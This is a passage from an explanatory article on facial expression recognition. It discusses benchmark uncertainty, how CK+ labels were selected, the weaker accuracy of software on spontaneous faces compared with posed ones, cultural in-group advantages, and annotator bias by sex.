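|---|---|---|
| 10 (JAFFE) | 4.7 points | 75.5% to 94.5% |
| 70 (KDEF) | 1.8 points | 81.4% to 88.6% |
| 118 (CK+, emotions) | 1.4 points | 82.2% to 87.8% |

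The range for ten people should be slightly wider still, because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It also applies only to people like those tested.

Counting pictures instead of people makes the standard error too small. Treating JAFFE's 213 pictures as independent gives √(0.85 × 0.15 / 213), or 2.4 points, about half the figure in the table. But 21 pictures of one woman are not independent, since whatever makes her anger hard to read affects all her angry pictures.

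Small differences between published scores therefore mean little. One JAFFE picture is worth 0.47 percentage points, so a program that leads by one point has labelled about two more pictures correctly. On CK+, a program that gets 317 of the 327 sequences right scores 96.9%, and one that gets 314 right scores 96.0%. Suppose both fail on the same five sequences, the first alone fails on five others, and the second alone on eight others. If the programs were equally good, each of these 13 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and 13 tosses give a split at least as uneven as eight to five 58% of the time.

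Comparing two programs on the same people is more precise than comparing their separate averages, because a difficult face usually lowers both scores. Confirming a small lead still takes many people. If the gap between the programs has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, the test needs about 400 people for a one-point lead to equal two standard errors. That is more than three times as many people as CK+ has with emotion labels.

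## Posed and selected expressions against everyday ones

A dataset of thousands of people could still prepare a classifier badly for everyday faces if they all held strong, textbook expressions for the camera. Posed expressions tend to be strong because subjects try to make one emotion unmistakable. The dataset becomes even less like everyday faces when its makers drop the pictures in which subjects did not succeed. The effect of selection is easiest to trace in CK+, because its makers published their selection rules.

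### How CK+ got its emotion labels

The original Cohn-Kanade labels recorded only the expression each subject was asked to make. Lucey and colleagues judged these labels unreliable because subjects' attempts at an emotion often differed from its standard description in FACS, which codes facial movements as action units. For CK+, they checked every sequence with an emotion label against its action units.

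They began with a table in the FACS manual that lists the typical combination of action units for each emotion and its main variants. A sequence passed only if it matched the table exactly, so one extra or missing movement was enough to exclude it. A second, looser pass allowed extra movements that were consistent with the emotion. A lowered brow, for example, could accompany disgust but ruled out surprise. Each sequence still had to meet a minimum rule:

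| Label | Movements required | Sequences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Raised inner and outer brows, or raised upper eyelids, with the eyelids raised only slightly | 83 |
| Happiness | Lip corners pulled up | 69 |
| Disgust | Wrinkled nose or raised upper lip | 59 |
| Anger | Lips both tightened and pressed together | 45 |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised, brows lowered and lip corners pulled down, or one of two alternatives | 28 |
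| Fear | Inner and outer brows raised and drawn down together; the lowering may be absent if the upper eyelids are raised to the maximum | 25 |
| Contempt | Tightened lip corner (a dimple), on one or both sides | 18 |

In the last step, the researchers watched each clip from its start to its peak and judged whether it looked like the emotion. They needed this step because the action units described only the final frame.

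The process kept 327 of the 593 sequences. Some of the other 266 were never meant to show an emotion, since 17 of the 23 displays that subjects performed were not based on emotions. The rules also left out some ambiguous faces. Coders found raised lip corners in 111 sequences, of which only 69 are labeled "happy" and 42 have another label or none.

Lucey and colleagues corrected a real defect, but their rules also made the classifier's task easier. The rules require every "happy" sequence to contain pulled-up lip corners, so a program that detects this one movement can find all of them. The baseline program's 100% recall for happiness is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise the kinds of happy faces the rules excluded.

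JAFFE includes nearly every photograph taken for it, so it shows what selection would have removed. Lyons reports that the emotion word raters scored highest matched the one the woman had tried to pose for 100% of the happy pictures, 97% of the sad and surprised ones, 90% of the disgusted ones and 80% of the angry ones, but only 25% of the fearful ones. Raters more often saw surprise (31%) or disgust (28%) in the fear poses. A visual check like the one for CK+ would have removed most of JAFFE's fear class. JAFFE offers developers more varied poses than CK+, but most viewers would dispute its fear labels.

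According to *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)*, KDEF's makers told the actors to express each emotion strongly and clearly, and to rehearse for an hour before being photographed. Even so, many of the fearful faces are hard to read. Calvo and Lundqvist's raters recognised 79.3% of the fearful faces in a screened subset of KDEF. Lucey and colleagues cite another validation study that used one picture of each of the 70 actors per expression, and its raters recognised only 43% of the fearful faces. The procedures differed, so screening may not account for the whole gap.

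### What a classifier does with faint and mixed expressions

Everyday expressions rarely look like the ones in the FACS table. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not follow the typical pattern. Spontaneous expressions also tend to be smaller. *The portrait of Dorian Gray* reports two experiments in which the mouth widened faster and further in posed smiles than in spontaneous ones.

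Suppose a program gives the label "neutral" a fixed score of 4 and the label "happy" a score equal to the number of pixels by which the mouth has widened. For a posed smile of 8 pixels, the softmax probability of "happy" is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴), or 98%. For a polite smile of 3 pixels it is 27%, so the program answers "neutral". If the training set contains only 8-pixel smiles and resting faces, any cut-off between 0 and 8 pixels labels every training picture correctly, and the training data gives no evidence that 3 pixels should count as a smile.

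Mixed expressions cause a different problem. Someone who smiles in surprise might get a score of 5.0 for happiness and 5.2 for surprise. If the other scores are negligible, the probabilities are 45% and 55%. The program labels the face "surprise", as it would a surprised face with no smile, and the label doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

Smiles can be hard to sort into types. Lucey and colleagues had groups of viewers classify the spontaneous smiles in CK+, and assigned a type only if at least half the viewers chose it and no more than a quarter chose another. Of the 122 smiles, 54 met this standard, with 23 judged polite, 19 amused, 11 embarrassed or nervous, and one something else. The rule for posed sequences would make nearly all of these smiles candidates for "happy" because the lip corners are pulled up.

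Subtle expressions can reduce software's accuracy far more than people's. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test of a program called CERT, which was 89% accurate on intense, stereotypical expressions and 21% accurate on subtle ones. Human accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%. People could still read most of the subtle expressions, so the labels were mostly sound and the errors came from the program.

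### Tests from 2020 and 2021

Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, compared nine posed and five spontaneous video datasets. The spontaneous ones show people in a laboratory reacting to films or to tasks designed to provoke an emotion. In the first part of the study, 124 people, all white, each watched 81 of 162 short clips and divided 100 points of confidence among the six emotions, "other" and "neutral". Average recognition ranged from 34% to 83% across the datasets and was higher for the posed ones. Average recognition was 65.1% for people and 65.4% for Facet, a commercial program. People did better on clips they rated as intense and worse on clips they found more natural.

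The researchers then ran Facet on all 3,812 clips of basic emotions in the 14 datasets, which showed 855 people. It labelled 70.3% of the posed clips correctly and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones. Its accuracy was 97% on CK and on ADFES, a posed set from Amsterdam, but 26% on the spontaneous set DynEmo. Facet also detects action units, and the researchers used these to score how closely each clip matched the typical combination for its emotion. Posed clips averaged 51 and spontaneous clips 34. This score explained about a quarter of the variation in whether Facet labelled a clip correctly.

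Posing alone cannot explain the differences in accuracy. GEMEP is a posed set in which actors play out emotional scenarios. Viewers rated its clips the most intense of any set, yet Facet labelled only 34% of them correctly, compared with 58% for the spontaneous UT-Dallas set. The subjects in CK and ADFES performed prescribed expressions, while GEMEP's actors had more freedom. Facet's accuracy seems to have depended more on how standard the expressions were than on how strong they were.

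Differences other than expression explain some of the gap between posed and spontaneous clips. The spontaneous clips were generally longer, with smaller faces and more head movement, and Facet was less accurate when people tilted or moved their heads. Facet's score on CK may also overstate its accuracy, because CK was such a popular benchmark that commercial developers could well have trained on it.

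Dupré and colleagues kept the recording conditions more consistent. They used 467 posed clips from BU-4DFE and 470 spontaneous clips from UT-Dallas, both with frontal faces, steady cameras and good lighting. Fourteen people and eight commercial programs classified all 937 clips. The most common human answer matched the label for 72% of the clips, while the programs matched it for 48% to 62%, with Facet the best. The two best programs came close to human accuracy on the posed clips, but most programs were less accurate on the spontaneous ones. People and programs also made similar mistakes on the posed clips, but their mistakes were much less similar on the spontaneous ones.

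The two sets of clips had different mixes of emotions, which complicates the comparison. The posed clips were almost evenly divided among the six emotions, but 196 of the 470 spontaneous clips showed happiness and only three showed anger. A program that labelled every clip happy would have been right on 42% of the spontaneous clips and 17% of the posed ones. Happiness is usually the easiest expression to recognise, so the imbalance probably hid part of the programs' difficulty with spontaneous faces. However, the labels were the unvalidated opinions of the UT-Dallas dataset's makers, so errors in them may have exaggerated that difficulty.

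The largest drops appear in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, where Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021) tested three commercial systems: Microsoft's Azure Face API, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, and FaceReader. The standardised pictures were 1,246 frontal photographs from KDEF and three similar sets, 178 for each of the six emotions and neutral. The non-standardised ones were 1,387 film stills from SFEW, a dataset whose makers collected stills by searching subtitles for words that suggest emotion.

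The systems did not return a usable result for every still. Azure often failed to detect a face, and the researchers discarded FaceReader's results when its own quality score was below 70%. The usual accuracy figure leaves these stills out, while the last column of the table counts them as wrong.

| System | Standardised pictures, correct | Film stills, correct when the system gave a result | Film stills without a usable result | All film stills, correct |
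|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 81% | 57% | 20% | 45% |
| Face++ | 79% | 32% | 0.5% | 32% |
| FaceReader | 97% | 31% | 74% | 8% |

FaceReader was the best of the three systems on laboratory pictures but the worst on film stills, where it labelled about one in twelve correctly. A buyer who compared the systems only on KDEF and similar sets would have chosen it.

All three systems tended to label the actors' emotions as neutral. Azure recognised 94% of the neutral stills, but only 38% of its "neutral" answers were right. It recognised 3% of the fearful faces in the stills, compared with 46% of those in the standardised pictures. The 101 human raters also saw more neutral faces among the stills. Overall they did about as well as Azure, so some of these pictures are difficult to classify.

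Film stills are a rough substitute for everyday life, since film actors are posing too, though raters found the stills more genuine than the standardised pictures (5.6 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale). Lighting, camera angle and the ages of the people also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to posing alone. Still, the result shows that a score on standardised pictures indicates little about performance elsewhere.

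### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Those programs are now old. Facet was already off the market when Dupré and colleagues published their test, because Apple had bought its maker. Many developers have since turned to multimodal language models, general-purpose systems that accept pictures as well as text. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these models on 11,072 pictures from four in-the-wild datasets, with a list of labels to choose from. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 61.6% correctly. No model got much above 50% on AffectNet or 48% on SFEW, the source of Küntzler and colleagues' film stills.

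The earlier tendency to answer "neutral" also reappeared. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 23.2% overall, and most of its errors came from answering "neutral" when a picture was blurry. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82% for happiness, 43% for fear and 9% for contempt.

Posed laboratory pictures are unlikely to explain these results, because developers train general-purpose models on very large and varied collections. Small faces, poor picture quality and disputable labels probably account for much of the difficulty. Specialised training still helped, as a much smaller model trained on up to 360,000 labelled faces outperformed the leading general-purpose models.

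*FRAME VR* (2026) trained a model, SpontNet, on the spontaneous facial movements of people watching films in virtual reality, then also tested it on posed expressions. SpontNet was fairly good at detecting that an expression had occurred, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.48 for always giving the most common answer. It was poor at choosing among six emotions for both kinds of expression, with an accuracy of 32.2% on spontaneous ones and 32.4% on 1,421 posed sequences from another dataset, without further training.

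A predictor that used only the timeline, not facial data, chose the right emotion 70.3% of the time. Certain scenes presumably had the same emotion label for most viewers, regardless of their facial expressions. In everyday life, too, the situation may be a better clue to someone's reaction than their face, but a cropped photograph leaves the situation out.

Datasets of web pictures also contain posed expressions. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) judged 46.5% of 381 pictures from AffectNet and 35.3% of 380 from RAF-DB to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised. For other expressions, they looked for recognisable actors, single-colour backgrounds, or a person looking straight at the camera under what seemed to be studio lighting.

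These percentages are rough, because Khan and Stinson sampled equal numbers of each emotion, while the full datasets contain far more happy faces. The cheek rule is also doubtful, because people can raise their cheeks on purpose, and a real smile can be too slight to raise them. But the audit gives good reason to think that "in the wild" datasets often include posed expressions, even though their makers did not control the poses.

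### The case for posed sets

Posed sets became standard for practical reasons. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, point out that experimenters wanted to vary the emotion while holding lighting, gaze and head position constant, and that until recently they had few alternatives. Posed sets also supply expressions that are hard to obtain otherwise, since researchers cannot ethically terrify volunteers in a laboratory. Kim and colleagues found that some spontaneous datasets leave out anger or fear, probably because these emotions are difficult to provoke. The posed BU-4DFE set has 78 angry clips, compared with three in the spontaneous UT-Dallas sample.

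Posed sets also have an advantage in labeling, because their makers know what each subject was trying to show. The label for a spontaneous clip may come from the film the person was watching, the person's own report or a viewer's opinion, and these can disagree. Kim and colleagues report that people's recognition rates for spontaneous expressions have ranged from 15% to 65% across studies. A classifier that scores 45% on such clips may be misreading the faces, or the labels may be wrong.

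Dawel and colleagues tested one consequence of a stronger claim for posed sets, that they reproduce the physical form of real expressions, so it doesn't matter whether the person feels anything. They had 16 people rate each picture in samples from four widely used sets, including KDEF, from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine). In KDEF, 75% of the angry faces, 70% of the disgusted ones and 35% of the fearful ones were rated fake on average, compared with 10% of the happy ones. Raters can be wrong about what a person feels, but the ratings show that viewers notice something different about many posed faces. The sets also omit tears, blushing and the lowered gaze that often goes with sadness.

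Whether posed expressions are suitable depends on the use. Krumhuber and colleagues still recommend CK and ADFES for studies that need intense, easily recognised expressions, and Dawel and colleagues accept posed faces for experiments that need tight control, perhaps especially those on how people process what they see. Posed sets are also a fair test for software whose users will pose on request, such as an exercise program that asks patients to practise a smile, but the test subjects should still resemble the users. Dupré and colleagues cite a study in which Facet was right on 97% of standard posed photographs but only 63% of videos of people imitating such expressions.

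Posed sets are also useful for comparing groups of people. If a tester asks everyone for the same expressions under the same lighting, a difference in accuracy between two groups is less likely to come from the cameras or the situations. The comparison assumes that both groups respond to the request in the same way, which may not hold across cultures. It also measures only how well the program recognizes poses. A program could be equally accurate on both groups' strong poses but miss the fainter everyday smiles of one group.

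## How culture and annotators shape the labels

People in different countries may pose anger differently, and viewers in different countries may name different emotions for the same photograph. In either case, the correct label depends on the population. Adding pictures can fix a shortage of elderly faces, but if Japanese and American viewers disagree about a face, adding more American-labelled pictures will not train a network to give the Japanese answer.

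The reason lies in the loss. When annotators disagree about a picture, the average loss is lowest if the network gives each label a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it. Suppose that 34% of American annotators and 82% of Japanese annotators call a certain face angry. Training on American labels pushes the network towards 34%, and more American labels only bring it closer to that figure. If a share s of the labels comes from Japanese annotators, the target becomes

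p = 0.34 × (1 − s) + 0.82 × s

which is 0.39 when a tenth of the labels are Japanese and 0.58 when half are. Neither number describes any actual group of viewers. To match both groups, a developer has to train a separate network for each or tell the network whose reading to predict.

If people in one country pose anger by lowering their brows and people in another by pressing their lips together, a network trained on pictures from both can learn both forms. More pictures will not help where the same expression means anger in one country and disgust in another. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, lists several possible sources of cultural differences in expression. One is display rules, the learned norms about when to show, hide or exaggerate an emotion. Another is a kind of accent. People in many places smile when happy, but cultures differ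 in whether they usually smile with the mouth open or closed.

### JAFFE's fear poses

Before the JAFFE team took any photographs, Jiro Gyoba warned his colleagues that Japanese viewers would not reliably recognise fear poses. According to Lyons, earlier studies had found Japanese viewers less consistent than Western ones on negative expressions in general, and barely better than chance on fear. As Gyoba predicted, raters put fear first for only 25% of the fear poses, or roughly eight of about 32 pictures. Picking one of the six words at random would give 17%, or five or six pictures, and with so few pictures the difference could easily be luck.

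Perhaps the women posed fear in ways that viewers do not recognise, or perhaps Japanese viewers seldom see fear in faces that others call afraid. A stricter set of pictures helps to separate these explanations. Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, describes how he and Paul Ekman made JACFEE, a set of 56 expressions, half posed by white people and half by Japanese people. They took about 5,000 photographs of some 75 people, coded the muscle movements, and kept only pictures in which everyone showing a given emotion contracted the same muscles to the same degree. American judges gave fear the highest rating for 83% of the Japanese fear faces and 72% of the white ones, while Japanese judges did so for 44% and 32%.

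Both groups of judges saw the same faces, so the gap comes from how they read the faces or from differences in meaning between the English and Japanese words for fear. The freer posing in JAFFE may have lowered agreement further. A network that labels all of JAFFE's fear poses as fear gets a perfect score on that class but disagrees with Japanese viewers about three quarters of the time.

### American and Japanese viewers of the same faces

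Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba later joined the computer scientists Matthew Dailey and Garrison Cottrell and others to compare Japanese and American viewers directly in *Evidence and a Computational Explanation of Cultural Differences in Facial Expression Recognition* (*Emotion*, 2010). Each group was better than the other at classifying expressions posed by members of its own culture.

The gaps on individual pictures could be very large. Lyons reports that 82% of Japanese participants called one JAFFE anger pose angry, but only 34% of Americans did. For one disgust pose the figures were 66% and 18%, and 18% is about what guessing among six words would produce. Lyons chose these pictures as illustrations, so typical gaps are probably smaller. Still, if American annotators relabeled JAFFE by majority vote, the disgust pose would almost certainly get a different label.

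Japanese and American viewers were each better than the other group at classifying expressions posed by people from their own culture. To explain this, Dailey and colleagues trained a neural network model of expression recognition in either a Japanese or an American cultural context. The two versions showed the same pattern as the human viewers.

A simplified example shows how exposure alone can do this. Suppose a program tells anger from disgust only by how far the brow is lowered. American posers lower the brow by 8 units for anger and 4 for disgust, and Japanese posers by 5 and 1. Training on American faces puts the cut-off near 6, so the program labels Japanese anger as disgust. Training on Japanese faces puts it near 3, so the program labels American disgust as anger. Although the two programs started out identical, each is right on every face from the culture it was trained on and on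 only half the faces from the other. A program trained on both sets could label all four expressions correctly with a cut-off of 4.5.

The simulation therefore removes the need to assume inborn differences between viewers or a preference for one's own group. It cannot show that exposure is the only cause in people, who also learn politeness rules and hear different emotion words.

### How large is the in-group advantage?

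Dailey and colleagues' finding is an example of the in-group advantage, people's tendency to read expressions better when the face comes from their own cultural group. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady's meta-analysis of 97 studies, found that people recognised emotions at better than chance levels across cultures but were more accurate with their own national, ethnic or regional group. The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, measured by such things as distance and telephone traffic. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minority groups than the reverse. Both results are consistent with the idea that exposure improves accuracy, since minorities usually see more of the majority than the majority sees of them.

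Summaries of the meta-analysis give different sizes for the effect. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a web page accompanying the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, gives average agreement as just under 80% for faces from the viewer's own culture and 68% for others. Matsumoto, who wrote a critical reply to the meta-analysis, quotes an average advantage of 9.3%.

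His main objection concerned the design of the studies. In 66 of the 97, researchers showed one set of faces to several groups of viewers. If Americans recognise American faces better than Japanese viewers do in such a study, they may have an in-group advantage, or they may score higher on all faces. Only a balanced design, in which each group judges both its own faces and the other's, can separate the two explanations. Of the 97 studies, 21 used one.

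Matsumoto's JACFEE data are balanced. The last column of the table is the average agreement with the intended emotion when groups judged faces from their own group, minus the average when they judged faces from the other group. A positive number means an in-group advantage.

| Emotion | American judges, white faces | American judges, Japanese faces | Japanese judges, white faces | Japanese judges, Japanese faces | Own group minus other group |
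|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 89% | 85% | 75% | 61% | −4.9 points |
| Contempt | 50% | 45% | 70% | 63% | −1.5 |
| Disgust | 81% | 81% | 71% | 69% | −1.3 |
| Fear | 72% | 83% | 32% | 44% | +0.8 |
| Happiness | 98% | 98% | 96% | 99% | +1.1 |
| Sadness | 91% | 95% | 78% | 74% | −3.7 |
| Surprise | 93% | 94% | 90% | 88% | −1.5 |

Americans agreed more often on fear whether the face was white or Japanese, so their 41-point lead on the white faces alone is not evidence of an in-group advantage. Averaged over the seven emotions, the own-group difference is −1.5 points, so these pictures give no sign of one.

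Matsumoto also recalculated the meta-analysis using only its balanced data, and the average advantage fell from 9.3% to 3.0%, which he called negligible. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 9 points, so the balanced data are consistent with no advantage and with one nearly as large as the original estimate. Elfenbein and Ambady reported that features of study design did not appear to change the size of the advantage.

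The two sides disagree mainly about what a fair test is. Matsumoto requires posers from both cultures to make identical movements, because otherwise a difference between judges might come from the pictures. Elfenbein and others believe the advantage comes from cultural differences in the movements themselves, and a set like JACFEE deliberately removes those differences. In a footnote, Matsumoto accepts that matching the faces artificially might eliminate the advantage, but says nobody had tested this properly.

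His result seems to be evidence against the explanation on Barrett's page, which attributes the advantage to people's greater experience with the facial structure of their own group. The JACFEE faces differ in structure but not in expression, and the advantage disappears. *Cultural in-group advantage*, a study of African American and European American faces and voices, offers similar evidence, since it found an advantage sometimes by culture and less often by race.

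Evidence for differences in facial movements came soon after the exchange. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, built faces from only the left or only the right half of each photograph and showed them to people in the United States, India and Japan. The in-group advantage was greater for the left-half faces. Both versions came from the same person, so viewers' prejudice about the person's ethnicity would not explain the difference. Zhang, Parmley and Wan (2015) cite a later study in which Quebecois and Gabonese posers used different muscles for several of the same emotions, including anger, sadness and happiness.

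The evidence that people recognize emotions better when expressed by members of their own culture may be stronger for voices than for photographs. Matsumoto noticed that five of the six studies that accounted for most of this in-group advantage in the balanced data used voices, and *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021) found an advantage that grew with the distance between the two cultures. For faces, Yan, Young and Andrews (2017), in *Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Perception and Recognition of Facial Expressions*, consider cultural differences quite small compared with the amount of agreement. That may be true on average, but a developer still has to worry about particular classes, because two groups can differ by only a few points on average and by 40 points in how often they see fear.

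### The dispute over universal expressions

The argument about the in-group advantage rests on an older one over whether people everywhere express the six basic emotions the same way. If they do, one set of labels could serve all populations, and cultural differences would be minor.

For the 2012 paper *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal*, Rachael Jack and colleagues used computer-animated faces instead of photographs of posers. Each animation combined facial muscle movements at random, and 30 people, half of them Western and half East Asian, said which emotion it showed, if any. From the answers, the researchers worked out which movements each person associated with each emotion, which gave them 180 patterns per culture, 30 for each emotion. When they grouped the patterns by similarity, the Western patterns fell into six groups, one per emotion. The East Asian patterns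 varied more within each emotion and overlapped between emotions.

Discover's *Do people from different cultures express emotions differently?* accepts that these data include surprising cultural differences, but disputes that they justify the paper's title. That doubt is reasonable, because the experiment measured what people expect an angry face to look like, which can differ from what angry people do. It also limited participants to six emotion categories. If East Asian participants divide up emotions differently, their patterns for those six words would overlap even if their own categories were distinct. Jack and colleagues later dropped that limit. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a 2026 review, describes their models of more than 60 emotions in both cultures, which pointed to four shared basic patterns instead of the usual six.

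Barrett and four other researchers reviewed the published evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance, but that the link varies greatly with culture, situation and person.

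A scowl can be weak evidence of anger. Suppose people scowl on 30% of the occasions when they are angry and on 5% of other occasions, and are angry 5% of the time. Then 1.5% of all moments are angry scowls and 4.75% are other scowls, so someone who scowls is angry only 24% of the time. A program that detected every scowl and labeled it anger would be wrong about three times in four. This is an argument against inferring feelings from expressions, but it also applies to expression labels when annotators record what they think a person feels.

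Alan Cowen, a psychologist whose company, Hume AI, develops software that interprets expressions, has supplied much of the evidence that expressions are similar across cultures. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to find 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

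English speakers in India labelled the clips used to train the network, so it applied one population's reading to every face. Because its categories were fixed, it would still have detected a difference if the same facial movement occurred at weddings in one region and funerals in another. But it could not detect an expression that its annotators had no category for, so it would tend to miss expressions particular to one culture.

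Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, asked people in several countries, including Japan, to record themselves on webcams while watching 2,185 short videos and to report what they felt. The researchers then fitted models that predicted the average feelings reported for each video from viewers' average facial expressions.

| Model fitted to | Used on | Correlation with raw expressions | Correlation after adjusting for intensity |
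|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese viewers | American viewers | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| American viewers | Japanese viewers | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Models applied to the country they were fitted to scored 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The American model did not work in Japan until the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country moved their faces. They did this by subtracting the country's average from each measurement and dividing by the country's standard deviation. Suppose Americans raise their lip corners by 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and Japanese viewers by 3 units, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A rise of 6 units then counts as 0, an ordinary smile, for an American and as +2, an unusually broad one, for a Japanese viewer.

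The researchers estimated that the two countries shared 16% of the variation in what expressions meant before the adjustment and 81% after it. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. This fits poorly with the idea that Asian cultures encourage people to exaggerate positive emotions, though people have less reason to exaggerate when they watch videos alone.

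The result supports the view that people share a common set of expressions but show them at different strengths. However, the Japanese group had only 61 people, compared with 1,332 who took the survey in English. All participants were told to use their faces expressively, which people in everyday life are not. Raters in the United States and a network trained on the judgements of English speakers in India described the expressions, so no Japanese annotators were involved.

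Even if Cowen and colleagues are right, a classifier trained on American faces would tend to label many of the fainter Japanese expressions neutral. The adjustment requires a sample of faces from each population and a way to determine which population's average to apply to each person. It also works much better for averages than for single faces. When the models predicted the average feeling from one person's reaction, the correlation was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

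### Annotators and the sex of the person in the picture

Annotators who share a culture can still apply labels unevenly. Chen and Joo, in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), asked whether they are equally likely to call a man and a woman happy when both make the same facial movements. For happiness, the movements are raised cheeks (unit 6) and pulled-up lip corners (unit 12). Annotations are unbiased by their definition if

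P(happy | unit 6, unit 12, man) = P(happy | unit 6, unit 12, woman)

If this formula left out the action units, a dataset in which women actually smile more than men would look biased even if every label were correct.

The researchers used OpenFace, a free program, to detect the two movements in laboratory and web datasets. They first checked it on 24,600 pictures coded by experts, and its accuracy was almost identical for men and women. The table gives the share of faces labelled happy.

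| Dataset | Both movements, men | Both movements, women | Lip corners only, men | Lip corners only, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 84% | 77% | too few pictures | too few pictures |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88% | 89% | 38% | 49% |
| ExpW (web) | 80% | 87% | 66% | 77% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 81% | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand (web) | 78% | 86% | 61% | 73% |

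The differences in the table are statistically significant for the web datasets but not for the laboratory ones. For anger the pattern reversed, and annotators of web pictures were more likely to label men than women as angry. Younger people were more likely than older ones to be labeled "happy". Chen and Joo found no systematic bias by race, but their test was weak because the datasets contained mostly white people.

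They credit the laboratory sets' better results to careful checking by experts, but sample size is at least part of the explanation. The gap between men and women in the Chicago set's "lip corners only" faces is 10 points, almost the same as in ExpW, but the Chicago set has 1,207 pictures and ExpW has 91,793. KDEF is protected from annotator bias because its labels record the pose each person was asked to make, not an annotator's opinion of the face.

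Chen and Joo also argue that any remaining gap must come from the annotators, because OpenFace is equally accurate on both sexes. But some of the measured gap may come from women smiling more in web pictures. Suppose 80% of the women and 50% of the men in a dataset are really smiling, OpenFace is right 89% of the time for both, and the annotators never make a mistake. Of the people OpenFace marks as smiling, 97% of the women and 89% of the men really are, so the annotators would call a larger share of these women happy. Chen and Joo cite better evidence of a stereotype from psychological experiments, in which viewers judged women's faces happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense.

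Networks trained on the labels also show the gap, whatever its source. A network trained on AffectNet's hand-labelled pictures labelled about half a million more for the dataset. Among faces with neither movement, it labelled 24% of the women and 15% of the men happy. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on Chicago pictures chosen so that 36% of each sex were happy. It labelled 39% of the women and 33% of the men happy. They then changed some of ExpW's labels at random until men and women with the same action units were equally often labelled happy. A network trained on the changed labels rated 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men happy. The second training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination of movements, which may have contributed to the improvement.

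Deliberately altering labels is hard to defend, so Chen and Joo proposed changing the loss instead. Their method takes three pictures at a time: i and j, which share the same action units, and k, which has different ones. It adds a penalty

max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + α)

where d is the squared distance between two pictures in the network's internal features and α is a chosen margin. With d(i, j) = 3, d(i, k) = 4 and α = 2, the penalty is 1. It falls to zero once k is at least 2 units further from i than j is. Training therefore draws together a man and a woman who make the same movements, even if annotators gave them different labels. A weight on the penalty sets how far the network may depart from those labels.

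In five runs on ExpW, the new method reduced the average gap between the shares of women and men labelled happy from 5.9 percentage points to 0.6. Four existing methods, several of them designed for unequal numbers of men and women, left gaps of 2.9 to 7.6 points. With a smaller network and less training data, the new method reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8. A small gap does not guarantee accuracy, since a program that labelled everybody happy would have no gap.

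The method assumes that the same facial movements deserve the same label whoever makes them. That is sensible for men and women judged by the same annotators, but it could do harm across cultures. If a slight rise of the lip corners is a broad smile by Japanese standards and barely a smile by American ones, a loss that draws together the representations of a Japanese and an American face making that movement would train the network to ignore a difference that Japanese viewers can see.

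## Unequal numbers by sex, age and race: measuring the imbalance and its effect

A dataset can link women with happiness because annotators read the same smile differently on a woman and a man. Even with no labelling errors, the choice of pictures can create the same link. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) reports that women make up 51% of the faces in AffectNet's training pictures, but 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones. CK+ has a simpler imbalance, since most of its subjects are Euro-American.

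*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023), an earlier paper from the same Spanish group, distinguishes representational bias from stereotypical bias. Representational bias means that groups appear in unequal numbers in the dataset. Stereotypical bias means that a group and a label occur together more or less often than their overall numbers would predict. JAFFE contains only women, so it has the greatest possible representational bias by sex but cannot have stereotypical bias by sex. AffectNet has almost equal numbers of women and men, but its labels are linked to sex.

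### Formulas for the two kinds of bias

The 2023 paper compares 17 measures and finds many of them redundant. For representational bias, it recommends one that ecologists use to describe how diverse an ecosystem is, the effective number of species. For people, this becomes an effective number of groups:

ENS = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ))

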